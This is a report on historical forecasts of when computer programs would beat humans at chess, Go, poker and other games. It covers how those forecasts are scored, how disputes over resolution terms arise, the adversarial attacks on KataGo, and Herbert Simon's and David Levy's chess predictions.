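# Forecasts of computer game-playing milestones and how they fared

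## The games, the ratings and how a forecast is scored

A game milestone is a stated level of play, such as beating the world champion in a match, that a computer program has reached or may reach. People have been predicting when programs would reach such milestones since the early years of computing. Claude Shannon described a design for a chess program in 1950, and in 1957 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Champions, bookmakers and survey respondents have since made forecasts for chess, Go, poker, bridge and video games.

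Games are convenient for studying forecasts because their rules stay the same and they usually produce a winner. A forecast still needs terms of resolution, which are conditions, agreed beforehand, for deciding whether and when it came true. These should state which opponent the program must beat, over how many games and on what hardware, but older forecasts seldom include such details. In this report, "superhuman" means stronger than the best human players under stated conditions.

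### How a program chooses a move

Most programs for board games combine search with evaluation. From the current position, the program generates every legal move, then every legal reply to each, and so on up to a set limit. One move by one side is a ply, so a four-ply search covers two moves by each player. At the end of each sequence of moves, the program applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A simple one for chess compares the total value of each side's pieces and adjusts for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards from these numbers, choosing the highest when it is to move and the lowest when the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will play well.

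The number of lines makes deep search difficult. If each position has b legal moves, a search of d plies ends in about b^d positions. White has 20 first moves in chess, while the first player in Go can choose any of 361 points. After four plies there are about 197,000 sequences in chess and 16.7 billion in Go. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won the 1997 chess match, examined 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the chess sequences would take a thousandth of a second and the Go sequences nearly a minute and a half. A four-ply search is far too shallow for strong play at either game.

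Alpha-beta search reduces the work by skipping any line that one of the players could avoid by choosing a better move earlier. In the best case this cuts b^d to roughly b^(d/2), so a program can search about twice as deep in the same time. The work still grows exponentially with depth. A typical chess position offers around 40 moves, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about six even with ideal pruning. In Go, which typically offers some 250 moves, the multiplier is about sixteen.

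Better evaluation can make up for shallower search. Michael Buro, who wrote the Othello program Logistello, found that an older program, Bill, searching eight or nine plies, played only about as well as Logistello searching three. In Go, evaluation was the obstacle. Counting stones is a poor way to judge who is ahead, because a group's worth depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

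Monte Carlo tree search made it possible to choose moves without a handwritten formula. It samples many continuations, searches the promising ones more deeply and bases its choice on the results. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later added neural networks. Its AlphaZero program, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started from random play and trained only on games against itself. Its network guided the search by estimating which moves were worth examining and who was likely to win. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was superhuman at chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

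All of this assumes that the program can see the whole position. In hidden-information games, it cannot. Poker players hold private cards, and each Stratego player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. The program has to allow for every position it might be in and avoid revealing its own hidden information. Opponents soon stop calling a poker player who bets only on strong hands, so a good strategy includes bluffing at a suitable frequency. Designers therefore often aim for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

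The number of possible states can also be enormous. Physics Today puts it at 10^164 for a form of Texas hold 'em poker and 10^535 for Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes search as intractable in Stratego and presents DeepNash, a program DeepMind built without search.

### Ratings, ranks and stones

Many forecasts rest on a measure of playing strength. The most common is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If two players have ratings A and B, the expected score of the player rated A is

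E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give this as the standard formula for rating American tournaments. For a player 200 points stronger than the opponent, it works out at 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. The international chess federation uses a printed table instead of the formula, and there too, in FIDE (2023), a gap of 198 to 206 points corresponds to 0.76. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning. A player could reach 76 points in 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

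After an event, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. Under the American rules, an experienced player who was expected to score two points from four games but scores three gains about 15 rating points.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it, and a program that has played only other programs has no reliable place on the human scale. Subject to that caution, the best chess programs are now rated far above the best humans. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) counts only 13 people who have ever had an international rating of 2800 or more, and puts the best programs above 3600. An advantage of 800 points corresponds to an expected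 score of 0.99.

Ratings also allow indirect comparisons. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but they played only three games, too few to estimate its win rate precisely. That October, DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie faced, a rating gap of about 350 points. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasoned that if the May version could have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the new version would win more than half, and so dated top-level play to 2017. This argument assumes that rating gaps add up across pairings, as they do in Elo's model, but a particular opponent's style can make that assumption fail.

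Go players more often speak of ranks than ratings. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for beginners, down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player starts with on the board. Professional ranks are much closer together, and computer-go.info counts each as a third of a stone.

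Handicaps made it possible to measure Go programs long before they could play a strong human on even terms. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom the site treats as amateur 6 dan, each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. Handtalk won two of the three games. A 6-dan player giving 11 stones plays at an effective strength of about 6 kyu, so the results put the program near that level. Such estimates are rough because the site mixes ranks from several countries and online servers, and assumes that a handicap stone is worth the same at every level of play.

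### Dates of the main milestones

The dates below are those of well-known matches or published results. The level reached differs a good deal from one game to another.

| Game | Date | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1979 | BKG 9.8 | Beat world champion Luigi Villa 7–1 in a short exhibition match |
| Backgammon | 1998 | TD-Gammon | Lost to world champion Malcolm Davis by eight points over 100 games |
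| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook | Took the man-machine world title when Marion Tinsley withdrew through ill health after six draws |
| Chess | May 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Othello | August 1997 | Logistello | Beat world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 |
| Go | March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, 4–1 |
| Go | May 2017 | AlphaGo | Beat top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 |
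| Poker, heads-up (two players) | January 2017 | Libratus | Beat four professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em |
| Poker, six players | July 2019 | Pluribus | Beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em |
| Dota 2 (team video game) | April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 with a restricted choice of characters |
| StarCraft II (strategy video game) | October 2019 | AlphaStar | Reached Grandmaster, the top league of the online ladder |
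| Bridge | March 2022 | NooK | Outscored world champions at card play, without bidding |
| Stratego | 2022 | DeepNash | Reached human-expert level online |
| Stratego | 2025 | Ataraxos | Beat Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws |
| Diplomacy (negotiation board game) | November 2022 | Cicero | Reached human level in online games |

The table has two rows for backgammon because dice make a short match a poor test of skill. BKG 9.8 won its 1979 match against Villa, but Hans Berliner, who wrote the program, went over the games and concluded that Villa had played better. TD-Gammon lost its match, but experts judged it level with the best human players.

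Chance affects hidden-information games in a similar way. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) explains that strong Stratego play involves so much deliberate randomness that competent players beat top players more often than in chess. This was one reason for giving Niemeijer a long series against Ataraxos. In poker, Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate in the six-player game than Libratus did heads-up, though Noam Brown, one of Pluribus's creators, still called its performance superhuman.

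The bridge row covers only part of the game. Each deal begins with bidding, in which players state how many tricks they expect to take. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* confirms that the tournament left bidding out. Brown, quoted by Fortune (2022), called it "the hardest part" and objected to headlines that announced a win at bridge.

### Measuring the error

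The obvious way to score a forecast is to count the years by which it missed. Simon's ten-year forecast ran out in 1967 and Deep Blue won in 1997, so Simon was 30 years too early.

Measuring error in years favors forecasts made shortly before the event. Someone who predicted at the start of 2014 that Go would take another ten years would have missed by about eight years, while Simon missed by 30. But AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so the actual wait was only 2.2 years. Dividing the predicted wait by the actual wait allows for this. A ratio below 1 means that the forecast date was too early, and a ratio above 1 means that it was too late. Simon's ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, and the hypothetical Go forecaster's is 10/2.2, or about 4.5. A ratio of 4 would be proportionally as large an error as Simon's 0.25, so the Go forecast was slightly worse.

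The ratio has weaknesses too. It swings widely when the event follows soon after the forecast. The imaginary forecaster's ratio rises to 5.7 if the Go milestone is AlphaGo's win over the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and falls to 3 if it is the win over Ke Jie. A milestone not yet reached has no final ratio, only an upper limit that drops each year. The ratio can't be calculated for a forecast of "never", because there is no predicted wait to divide.

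Forecasts that come with probabilities allow a better test, the Brier score. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecaster who gives a program an 80 percent chance of winning a match:

- The program wins: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The program loses: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. The measure comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. The original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here.

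The score removes that temptation. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q and announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives events an 80 percent chance should be wrong one time in five, and checking that takes many forecasts. There are few game milestones, and most people who forecast one never forecast another.

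A bare date is harder to score because it leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Someone who says "about 2025" may be firmly convinced or may have decades of doubt on either side. If the event comes in 2016, the forecast is nine years off either way, but the doubtful forecaster may have thought 2016 quite possible, while the convinced one may have ruled it out. Turning the date into a probability afterward means guessing how sure the forecaster was. If Simon had put 90 percent on his ten-year chess forecast, its Brier score would be 0.81; at 60 percent, it would be 0.36.

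The problem is also common outside games. In a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in past long-range forecasts. He found that many were too vague to judge and that forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence. If a forecaster instead gives a 10 percent chance by one year and a 50 percent chance by a later one, each forecast gets a Brier score when its deadline passes, even if the milestone hasn't been reached.

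## What counts as a machine beating humans

The date on which a forecast comes true depends on its wording. AlphaGo fulfilled a forecast that a Go program would beat "a professional" when it beat Fan Hui, but it took another 19 months to fulfill a forecast about "the best player in the world" by beating the top-ranked Ke Jie. Other differences in wording have moved the date much further.

### Which humans, and for what title

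A forecast that a machine would beat the world chess champion was ambiguous in 1997, because chess had two champions. Kasparov had broken with the international chess federation in 1993 and held a rival title, while Anatoly Karpov held the federation's. In October 1997, members of a mailing list argued over whether Deep Blue had fulfilled Simon's forecast. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought it had not, because IBM had tuned the machine to beat Kasparov and it would probably have lost to somebody with a very different style in the qualifying rounds for a championship. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so nobody could check.

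A forecast that requires an official title may never come true, however strong programs become. No chess program is world champion, because the federation doesn't let programs compete. In checkers, Chinook earned the right to challenge for the human title in 1990, but the checkers federations refused to sanction the match and created a separate man-machine title instead. Marion Tinsley won the first match for that title in 1992, with four wins to Chinook's two in 40 games. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch, so Chinook took the title without ever beating him in a match.

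Some forecasting questions ask only whether a program has the skill to win an event. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when a program would play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, all three judges who later assessed the question accepted Pluribus's 2019 win, although it had not come in that tournament. This wording lets a program reach the milestone without entering the event, but somebody has to judge whether it plays well enough.

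A program's result against a team is hard to compare with a result against one player, because two experts may catch each other's mistakes or get in each other's way. In March 1998, for example, the Scrabble program Maven won six games to three against the world champion and the runner-up, who played as a team.

### How many games

Deep Blue won two games against Garry Kasparov in their 1997 match, lost one and drew three. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, objected that a single six-game match could not settle which player was stronger. World championship matches between humans had lasted from 16 to 48 games.

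The objection has merit because a one-point victory in a six-game match is weak evidence that the winner is the better player. Two equal players who draw half their games each have about a 39 percent chance of winning such a match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, so he was ahead 6½–5½ over the two matches, though IBM had improved the machine in between.

The forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match clearly came true in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue may also have been the stronger player by then, but six games were too few to establish that.

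### How large a margin

Poker forecasts need a margin even more, because luck with the cards can hide a difference in skill for thousands of hands. In April and May 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold 'em against four leading professionals. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers used duplicate scoring, in which they paired the professionals and dealt one member of each pair the cards that Claudico held against the other.

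The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead. Bjorn Li won 529,033, Doug Polk 213,671 and Dong Kim 70,491, while Jason Les lost 80,482. Spice and Watts (2015) nevertheless described the result as a "statistical tie" in the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, because the lead fell just short of statistical significance. Tuomas Sandholm, who directed the project, pointed out that the lead was less than half of one percent of all the chips bet. Polk replied, "I wouldn't say that's a tie," as quoted by Crowe (2015) in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*.

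Sandholm's percentage is not very informative, because the total includes every chip that went back and forth. Poker players usually measure a win in big blinds per 100 hands, and by that measure the humans won by 9.16. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets, and was 100 chips in this match. Even Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's three creators, called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans" in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*. The win was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95 percent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also describes it as on the very edge of statistical significance.

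Polk's argument was stronger. Calling the result a "tie" suggests that the two sides were equally good, but missing the 95 percent level means only that the lead could have been due to luck.

The length of the match mattered too. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reported that the humans led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. The typical effect of luck on the total grows with the square root of the number of hands, so this lead was about 18 percent larger relative to luck than the final one. If the organizers had planned a match of that length, the humans might well have won by a significant margin. Forecasters should therefore insist that the number of hands be fixed beforehand.

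An earlier contest had allowed for close results. In 2007 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played four sessions against two professionals at limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, from the university, records the first session, which the humans lost by $70, as a "Statistical Draw". The humans won the match overall, but the organizers found no significant difference in skill over the 3,990 duplicated hands.

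In the 2017 rematch against Libratus, Claudico's successor, the professionals agreed to play 120,000 hands to improve the chance of a statistically significant result (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*). Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, a margin its developers called statistically significant in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. If the 2015 match was a draw, as Claudico's makers held, a forecast that a program would "hold top professionals to a draw" came true that May. A forecast of a statistically significant win did not come true until January 2017.

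### Hardware and restrictions

Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with hundreds of custom chess chips, so its 1997 win would not have fulfilled a forecast about personal computers. Such a forecast would have come true nine years later, in 2006, when Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a personal computer with two processors, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

In video games the dispute is usually about how the program sees and acts. StarCraft II players command armies on a map too large to fit on one screen, so a human has to keep moving the camera. In December 2018 AlphaStar, which could see every visible part of the map at once, beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. On average it acted less often than its opponents, but critics objected that in battle it could give bursts of precise commands that no human could match. A version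 that had to use the camera lost a live game to Komincz in January 2019.

DeepMind changed the conditions for the version it tested online later that year, which used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It reached Grandmaster with all three StarCraft races and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. The test was fairer, but the milestone was less ambitious, because the best professionals are far stronger than most Grandmasters. Alexander still listed beating the best human players as unmet.

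OpenAI Five was limited in which characters it could play. In Dota 2, two teams of five choose from more than 100 characters, called heroes. In mid-2018 OpenAI's program could play only matches in which both sides used the same five heroes. By August it had a pool of 18, and it lost both its games against professional teams at that year's world championship event. The pool was 17 when it beat OG in 2019, and it then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public.

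*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on another game of the same type, treats the small hero pool as OpenAI Five's main departure from the regular game. It also mentions simplified rules, such as a ban on buying certain items. OpenAI's own paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), acknowledges the limit but reports that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17. This suggests that a larger pool was feasible, but it doesn't show that the program could have beaten OG with one, because the experiment covered only early training and its test games used five heroes.

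### The same result with less training

Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated when a program would defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played, about 50,000. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, but after training on far more games. AlphaGo Zero, a version from 2017, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, roughly a hundred times the survey's limit, before winning 100–0 against the version that had faced Lee.

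The restriction changes the milestone from a test of strength to a test of how efficiently a program learns. Alexander gives median forecasts of mid-2024 from the 2016 survey and 2032 from Grace's 2022 repeat, and counts the milestone as unmet. A program could train on 50,000 complete games but examine billions of continuations while choosing its moves, and the wording leaves unclear whether those continuations count toward the limit. It is also unclear how the limit applies to a general-purpose model that has read every available book on Go.

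The two wordings here describe different achievements, but wording can also change forecasts when the achievement is meant to be the same. The 2016 respondents gave a median of 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when asked about automating every occupation.

### Whether superhuman means unbeatable

After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol called Go programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". Researchers later trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions for each move.

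The adversary leads KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats these stones as safe until it is too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The adversary does not otherwise play Go well. Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in games that the project published as *Human games*.

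Elo ratings cannot represent an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to a novice. A score of 973 out of 1,000 against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it, and therefore far above every human, including that novice.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that showed the attack. The original adversary won none of 400 games against a May 2023 KataGo network searching 600 positions a move. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again.

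Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. In each case they let the defended program search 65,536 positions a move, far beyond the 64 at which they considered KataGo superhuman:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** A new adversary won 56 percent of games against KataGo's network from May 2024.
- **Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn.** The last attacker won 42 percent, after using about a quarter of the defender's computing power for training.
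- **A different type of neural network, the vision transformer.** An adversary won 78 percent.

Defending against a known attack took fairly little effort, but the defenses did not work against new variations that a human would handle easily. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a defense that withstands newly trained attackers.

People disagree about whether Go programs with this weakness should be called "superhuman". One forum post is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) keeps the word and treats the weakness as a blind spot in a program that is otherwise stronger than any human. Both positions have some merit. A human champion who lost 14 games out of 15 to an amateur would not be considered the best player for long. But KataGo still beats professionals who play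 normally, and most forecasts about Go concerned that kind of game. "Stronger than the best humans" and "no human can beat it" are better treated as separate milestones. Go programs reached the first by 2017 but have not reached the second.

A match in July 2026 gave some idea of the gap in normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after losing the first game. Shin started each game with two handicap stones, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Even with these advantages, most observers had expected Shin to lose, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

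### A resolution clause for Go

A forecaster who wanted to avoid these disputes could have written:

> This forecast comes true when a computer program wins more games than it loses in a match against a player in the top ten of a rating list named in advance. The match must have at least five games, with the number fixed beforehand, on a full-size board without handicap. Exhibition matches count. Each side must have at least one hour per game. The program may use any hardware and any amount of training, but no human may help it choose moves. The forecast counts as met on the day of the last game. Three judges named in advance settle any doubt by majority vote.

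AlphaGo met these terms on March 15, 2016. By design, they require a match win, not proof of greater strength. Against an equal opponent, a player would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time. A test at the 5 percent significance level would have required a 5–0 result, so Lee's single win would have left the question open.

Small changes to the clause give very different answers:

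| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | March 15, 2016 |
| Any professional, not only the top ten | October 2015 |
| Only the top-ranked player, over at least three games | May 27, 2017 |
| Only the top-ranked player, still over at least five games | The Ke Jie match was too short to count |
| No more than 50,000 training games | Unmet at the time of the 2022 survey |
| The top-ranked player receives two stones, over at least three games | KataGo failed in July 2026 |

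A 2010 prediction that a program would beat a top player in 2016 would have been exactly right under the original clause, but at least six years too early with the limit on training games.

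## Researchers' forecasts for chess, 1957 to 1980

Herbert Simon made the ten-year chess forecast on November 14, 1957, in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, was co-author of the speech, which the society's journal printed as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contained four forecasts for the next ten years:

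- A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition."
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

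No chess program in 1967 was strong enough to be world champion, so the condition about the rules does not excuse the missed forecast. The international federation does bar programs, but the condition makes sense only for a program that could win the title if it were allowed to enter.

### The grounds for the forecast

In the speech, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which have numerical goals and a known method of calculation, from ill-structured ones, which have vague goals or no practical method. They thought most of an executive's decisions were ill-structured. People solve such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising options without checking everything. Simon and Newell believed they had the beginnings of a theory of how this works, and that computers could now solve problems this way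 too.

Newell and Simon's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in formal logic. They had conceived it in December 1955, according to the National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. In the speech, Simon also mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that composed music at the University of Illinois, and another that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. One program played "a pretty fair game of checkers," and several others had been programmed with "the rudiments of chess." Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs.

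Heuristics seemed likely to work in chess because human players clearly depend on them. Simon later told Stewart (1994), in *OMNI INTERVIEW*, that even a three-ply search covers thousands of positions, but grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. A program that could pick out the right 100 would not need a fast machine. The Logic Theorist had found proofs by this kind of selective search, so Simon and Newell expected programmers to find suitable heuristics for chess as well.

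Newell and Simon gave much less support for the figure of ten years. Their speech cited recent results and the speed of research, but no measurement of how well programs played chess or how quickly they were improving. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs, read about the program that Newell and Simon were developing with their colleague Cliff Shaw, and laughed at the forecast. In a memoir quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Berliner objected that the program had never played a tournament game and showed nothing like the skill of a master. In 1958 the program beat a secretary who had learned the rules an hour earlier, according to *Computers and Chess*, a history on Chess.com.

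By the 1967 deadline, the strongest program was probably Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. It played in several human tournaments and had a rating of around 1600. *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess* (Newborn, 2020) describes this as the level of a good high school player. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1600 should score about half a point in 100 games against someone rated 2500, which is the usual threshold for a grandmaster and was below the world champion's level.

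### Why it took forty years

Computers in 1967 were certainly too slow for the method that eventually won. Even in the late 1970s, the best programs examined at most about two million positions per move, by David Levy's estimate in a 1979 interview. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives a figure of about 18 billion for Deep Blue in three minutes, the average time for a move. If each extra ply multiplies the work by four, as Newborn estimates, this 9,000-fold increase allowed Deep Blue to search six or seven plies deeper.

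But Simon and Newell had expected good heuristics to make such speed unnecessary, so slow machines cannot fully explain their mistake. Better programming could also make up for much weaker hardware. Before a 2002 match against Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik used Fritz on a laptop to analyze the 1997 games between Kasparov and Deep Blue. In the foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), he recalls being shocked that Fritz chose better moves than Deep Blue had. This was one player's analysis, and the two programs did not play a match. Still, it suggests that the programmers of the 1960s lacked good methods as well as fast machines.

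The field was also very small. When Monty Newborn and a colleague organized the first tournament for chess programs in 1970, they found six entrants. In 1972, Levy met a group who had not told their university department about their program because they feared being accused of wasting computer time. As the field grew, programmers learned from each other at annual tournaments, which Levy thought was the main reason programs improved steadily. Müller and Schaeffer's chapter titles give the programs' strength as 1600 for 1957 to 1969 and 2000 for 1970 to 1978.

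More people working on chess programs might therefore have brought the milestone forward, but computers were also getting faster in those years, so the two effects are hard to separate. Even with a larger field, it took 27 years after that first tournament for a program to beat the world champion, so extra programmers in the 1960s probably could not have met a 1967 deadline.

The most serious mistake was about how to program chess skill. Claude Shannon had distinguished two approaches (summarized in Wall 2020, *Computer Chess Timeline*). A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth, which is now usually called brute force. A type B program, the kind Simon and Newell were relying on, examines only the important branches.

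In an early test in 1966 and 1967, a Soviet program played one from Stanford by telegraph. The Soviet program relied more on brute force and won clearly. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), Newborn recalls that Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, thought the Stanford program's selection rules had thrown out the good moves along with the bad.

Newborn illustrated the difficulty with a rule in some early programs against moving a knight to the edge of the board. The rule is right about 98 percent of the time, but the exceptions include some of the best moves in chess. If a program applied a rule this reliable on each of 40 moves, and the errors were independent, its chance of getting through the game without a mistake would be 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. A real program applies many such rules to thousands of positions for every move. Human players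 make exceptions without being able to explain how, so programmers could not get better rules just by asking them.

Simon did not accept that brute force had settled the question. In a 1997 article, he and Toshinori Munakata, another computer scientist, argued that chess knowledge accounted for most of Deep Blue's improvement between its two matches against Kasparov. They pointed out that its speed had only doubled, which added about half a ply of search with four or five moves worth examining at each ply, yet grandmasters saw a marked improvement in its play. Their explanation is reasonable for the year between the matches, but it does not show that Deep Blue did not need its enormous search.

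Selective search based on learned patterns eventually produced extremely strong chess in AlphaZero, which chose what to examine much as Simon thought a grandmaster did. But no programmer had written those patterns down, and AlphaZero needed far more powerful computers to learn them. Simon and Newell were right that good selection could replace a great deal of search, but wrong to think that programmers could soon write down the rules for it.

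### Simon's defense

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, asked Simon where the chess prediction had appeared in print. Simon gave him the reference and called all four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology," adding, "I would make them again, and for the same reasons." Rapaport posted the exchange as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

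The email does not explain in what way they had succeeded, but Simon gave reasons elsewhere. Gobet (2001), a former collaborator, wrote in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon* that Simon felt Deep Blue had vindicated the chess forecast and that the date was off by a small factor. An encyclopedia entry, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, gives Simon's own figure for the error in the date as a factor of four.

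Simon deserves credit for predicting that a computer would beat the best human player at all, decades before many people who knew more about chess accepted the idea. Grandmasters in 1970 mostly dismissed the possibility. As late as 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree on whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

However, a factor of four is a very generous allowance for the date. If a ten-year forecast made in November 1957 could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, any date from spring 1960 to November 1997 would count as correct. Deep Blue beat Kasparov six months before the end of that range. Nobody could have used such a broad forecast to plan research or justify buying computers.

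The other three forecasts do not help the defense much. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, tried to score all four for the mailing list that debated Deep Blue's win. The closest match Sullivan could think of for the theorem forecast was the Robbins problem, an algebra problem that a program solved in 1996. The program proved the result but did not discover it, since Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s. Sullivan had no example for music and found the psychology forecast hard to assess, although computer models had become influential in that field.

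Simon's claim about "the same reasons" is the weakest part of the defense. The chess forecast rested mainly on the promise of humanlike heuristics, but the program that fulfilled it worked mostly in another way. Gobet reports that this disappointed Simon.

Simon gave Berliner a different justification, saying that bold predictions motivate a field to pursue important goals. That may be a good reason to announce a target, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate, because a target can be useful even if its date is unrealistic. It is also unclear whether the prediction had this effect. Berliner, who later built the strong program Hitech at Carnegie Mellon, had started writing chess programs because of Greenblatt's success with Mac Hack, and Simon himself studied chess mainly to understand human thought.

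### David Levy's bets

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, in a friendly game at a party during an AI workshop in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 against it. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*).

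Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, so the stake was more than half a year's salary. He would collect if no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1978. Nobody wrote the terms down, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

Seymour Papert of MIT later offered to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years, but Levy thought this unfair to Papert and insisted on ten. Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program, each put in £250. In about 1974 Michie added another £250, along with a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one that Michie had helped develop. This brought the total to £1,250.

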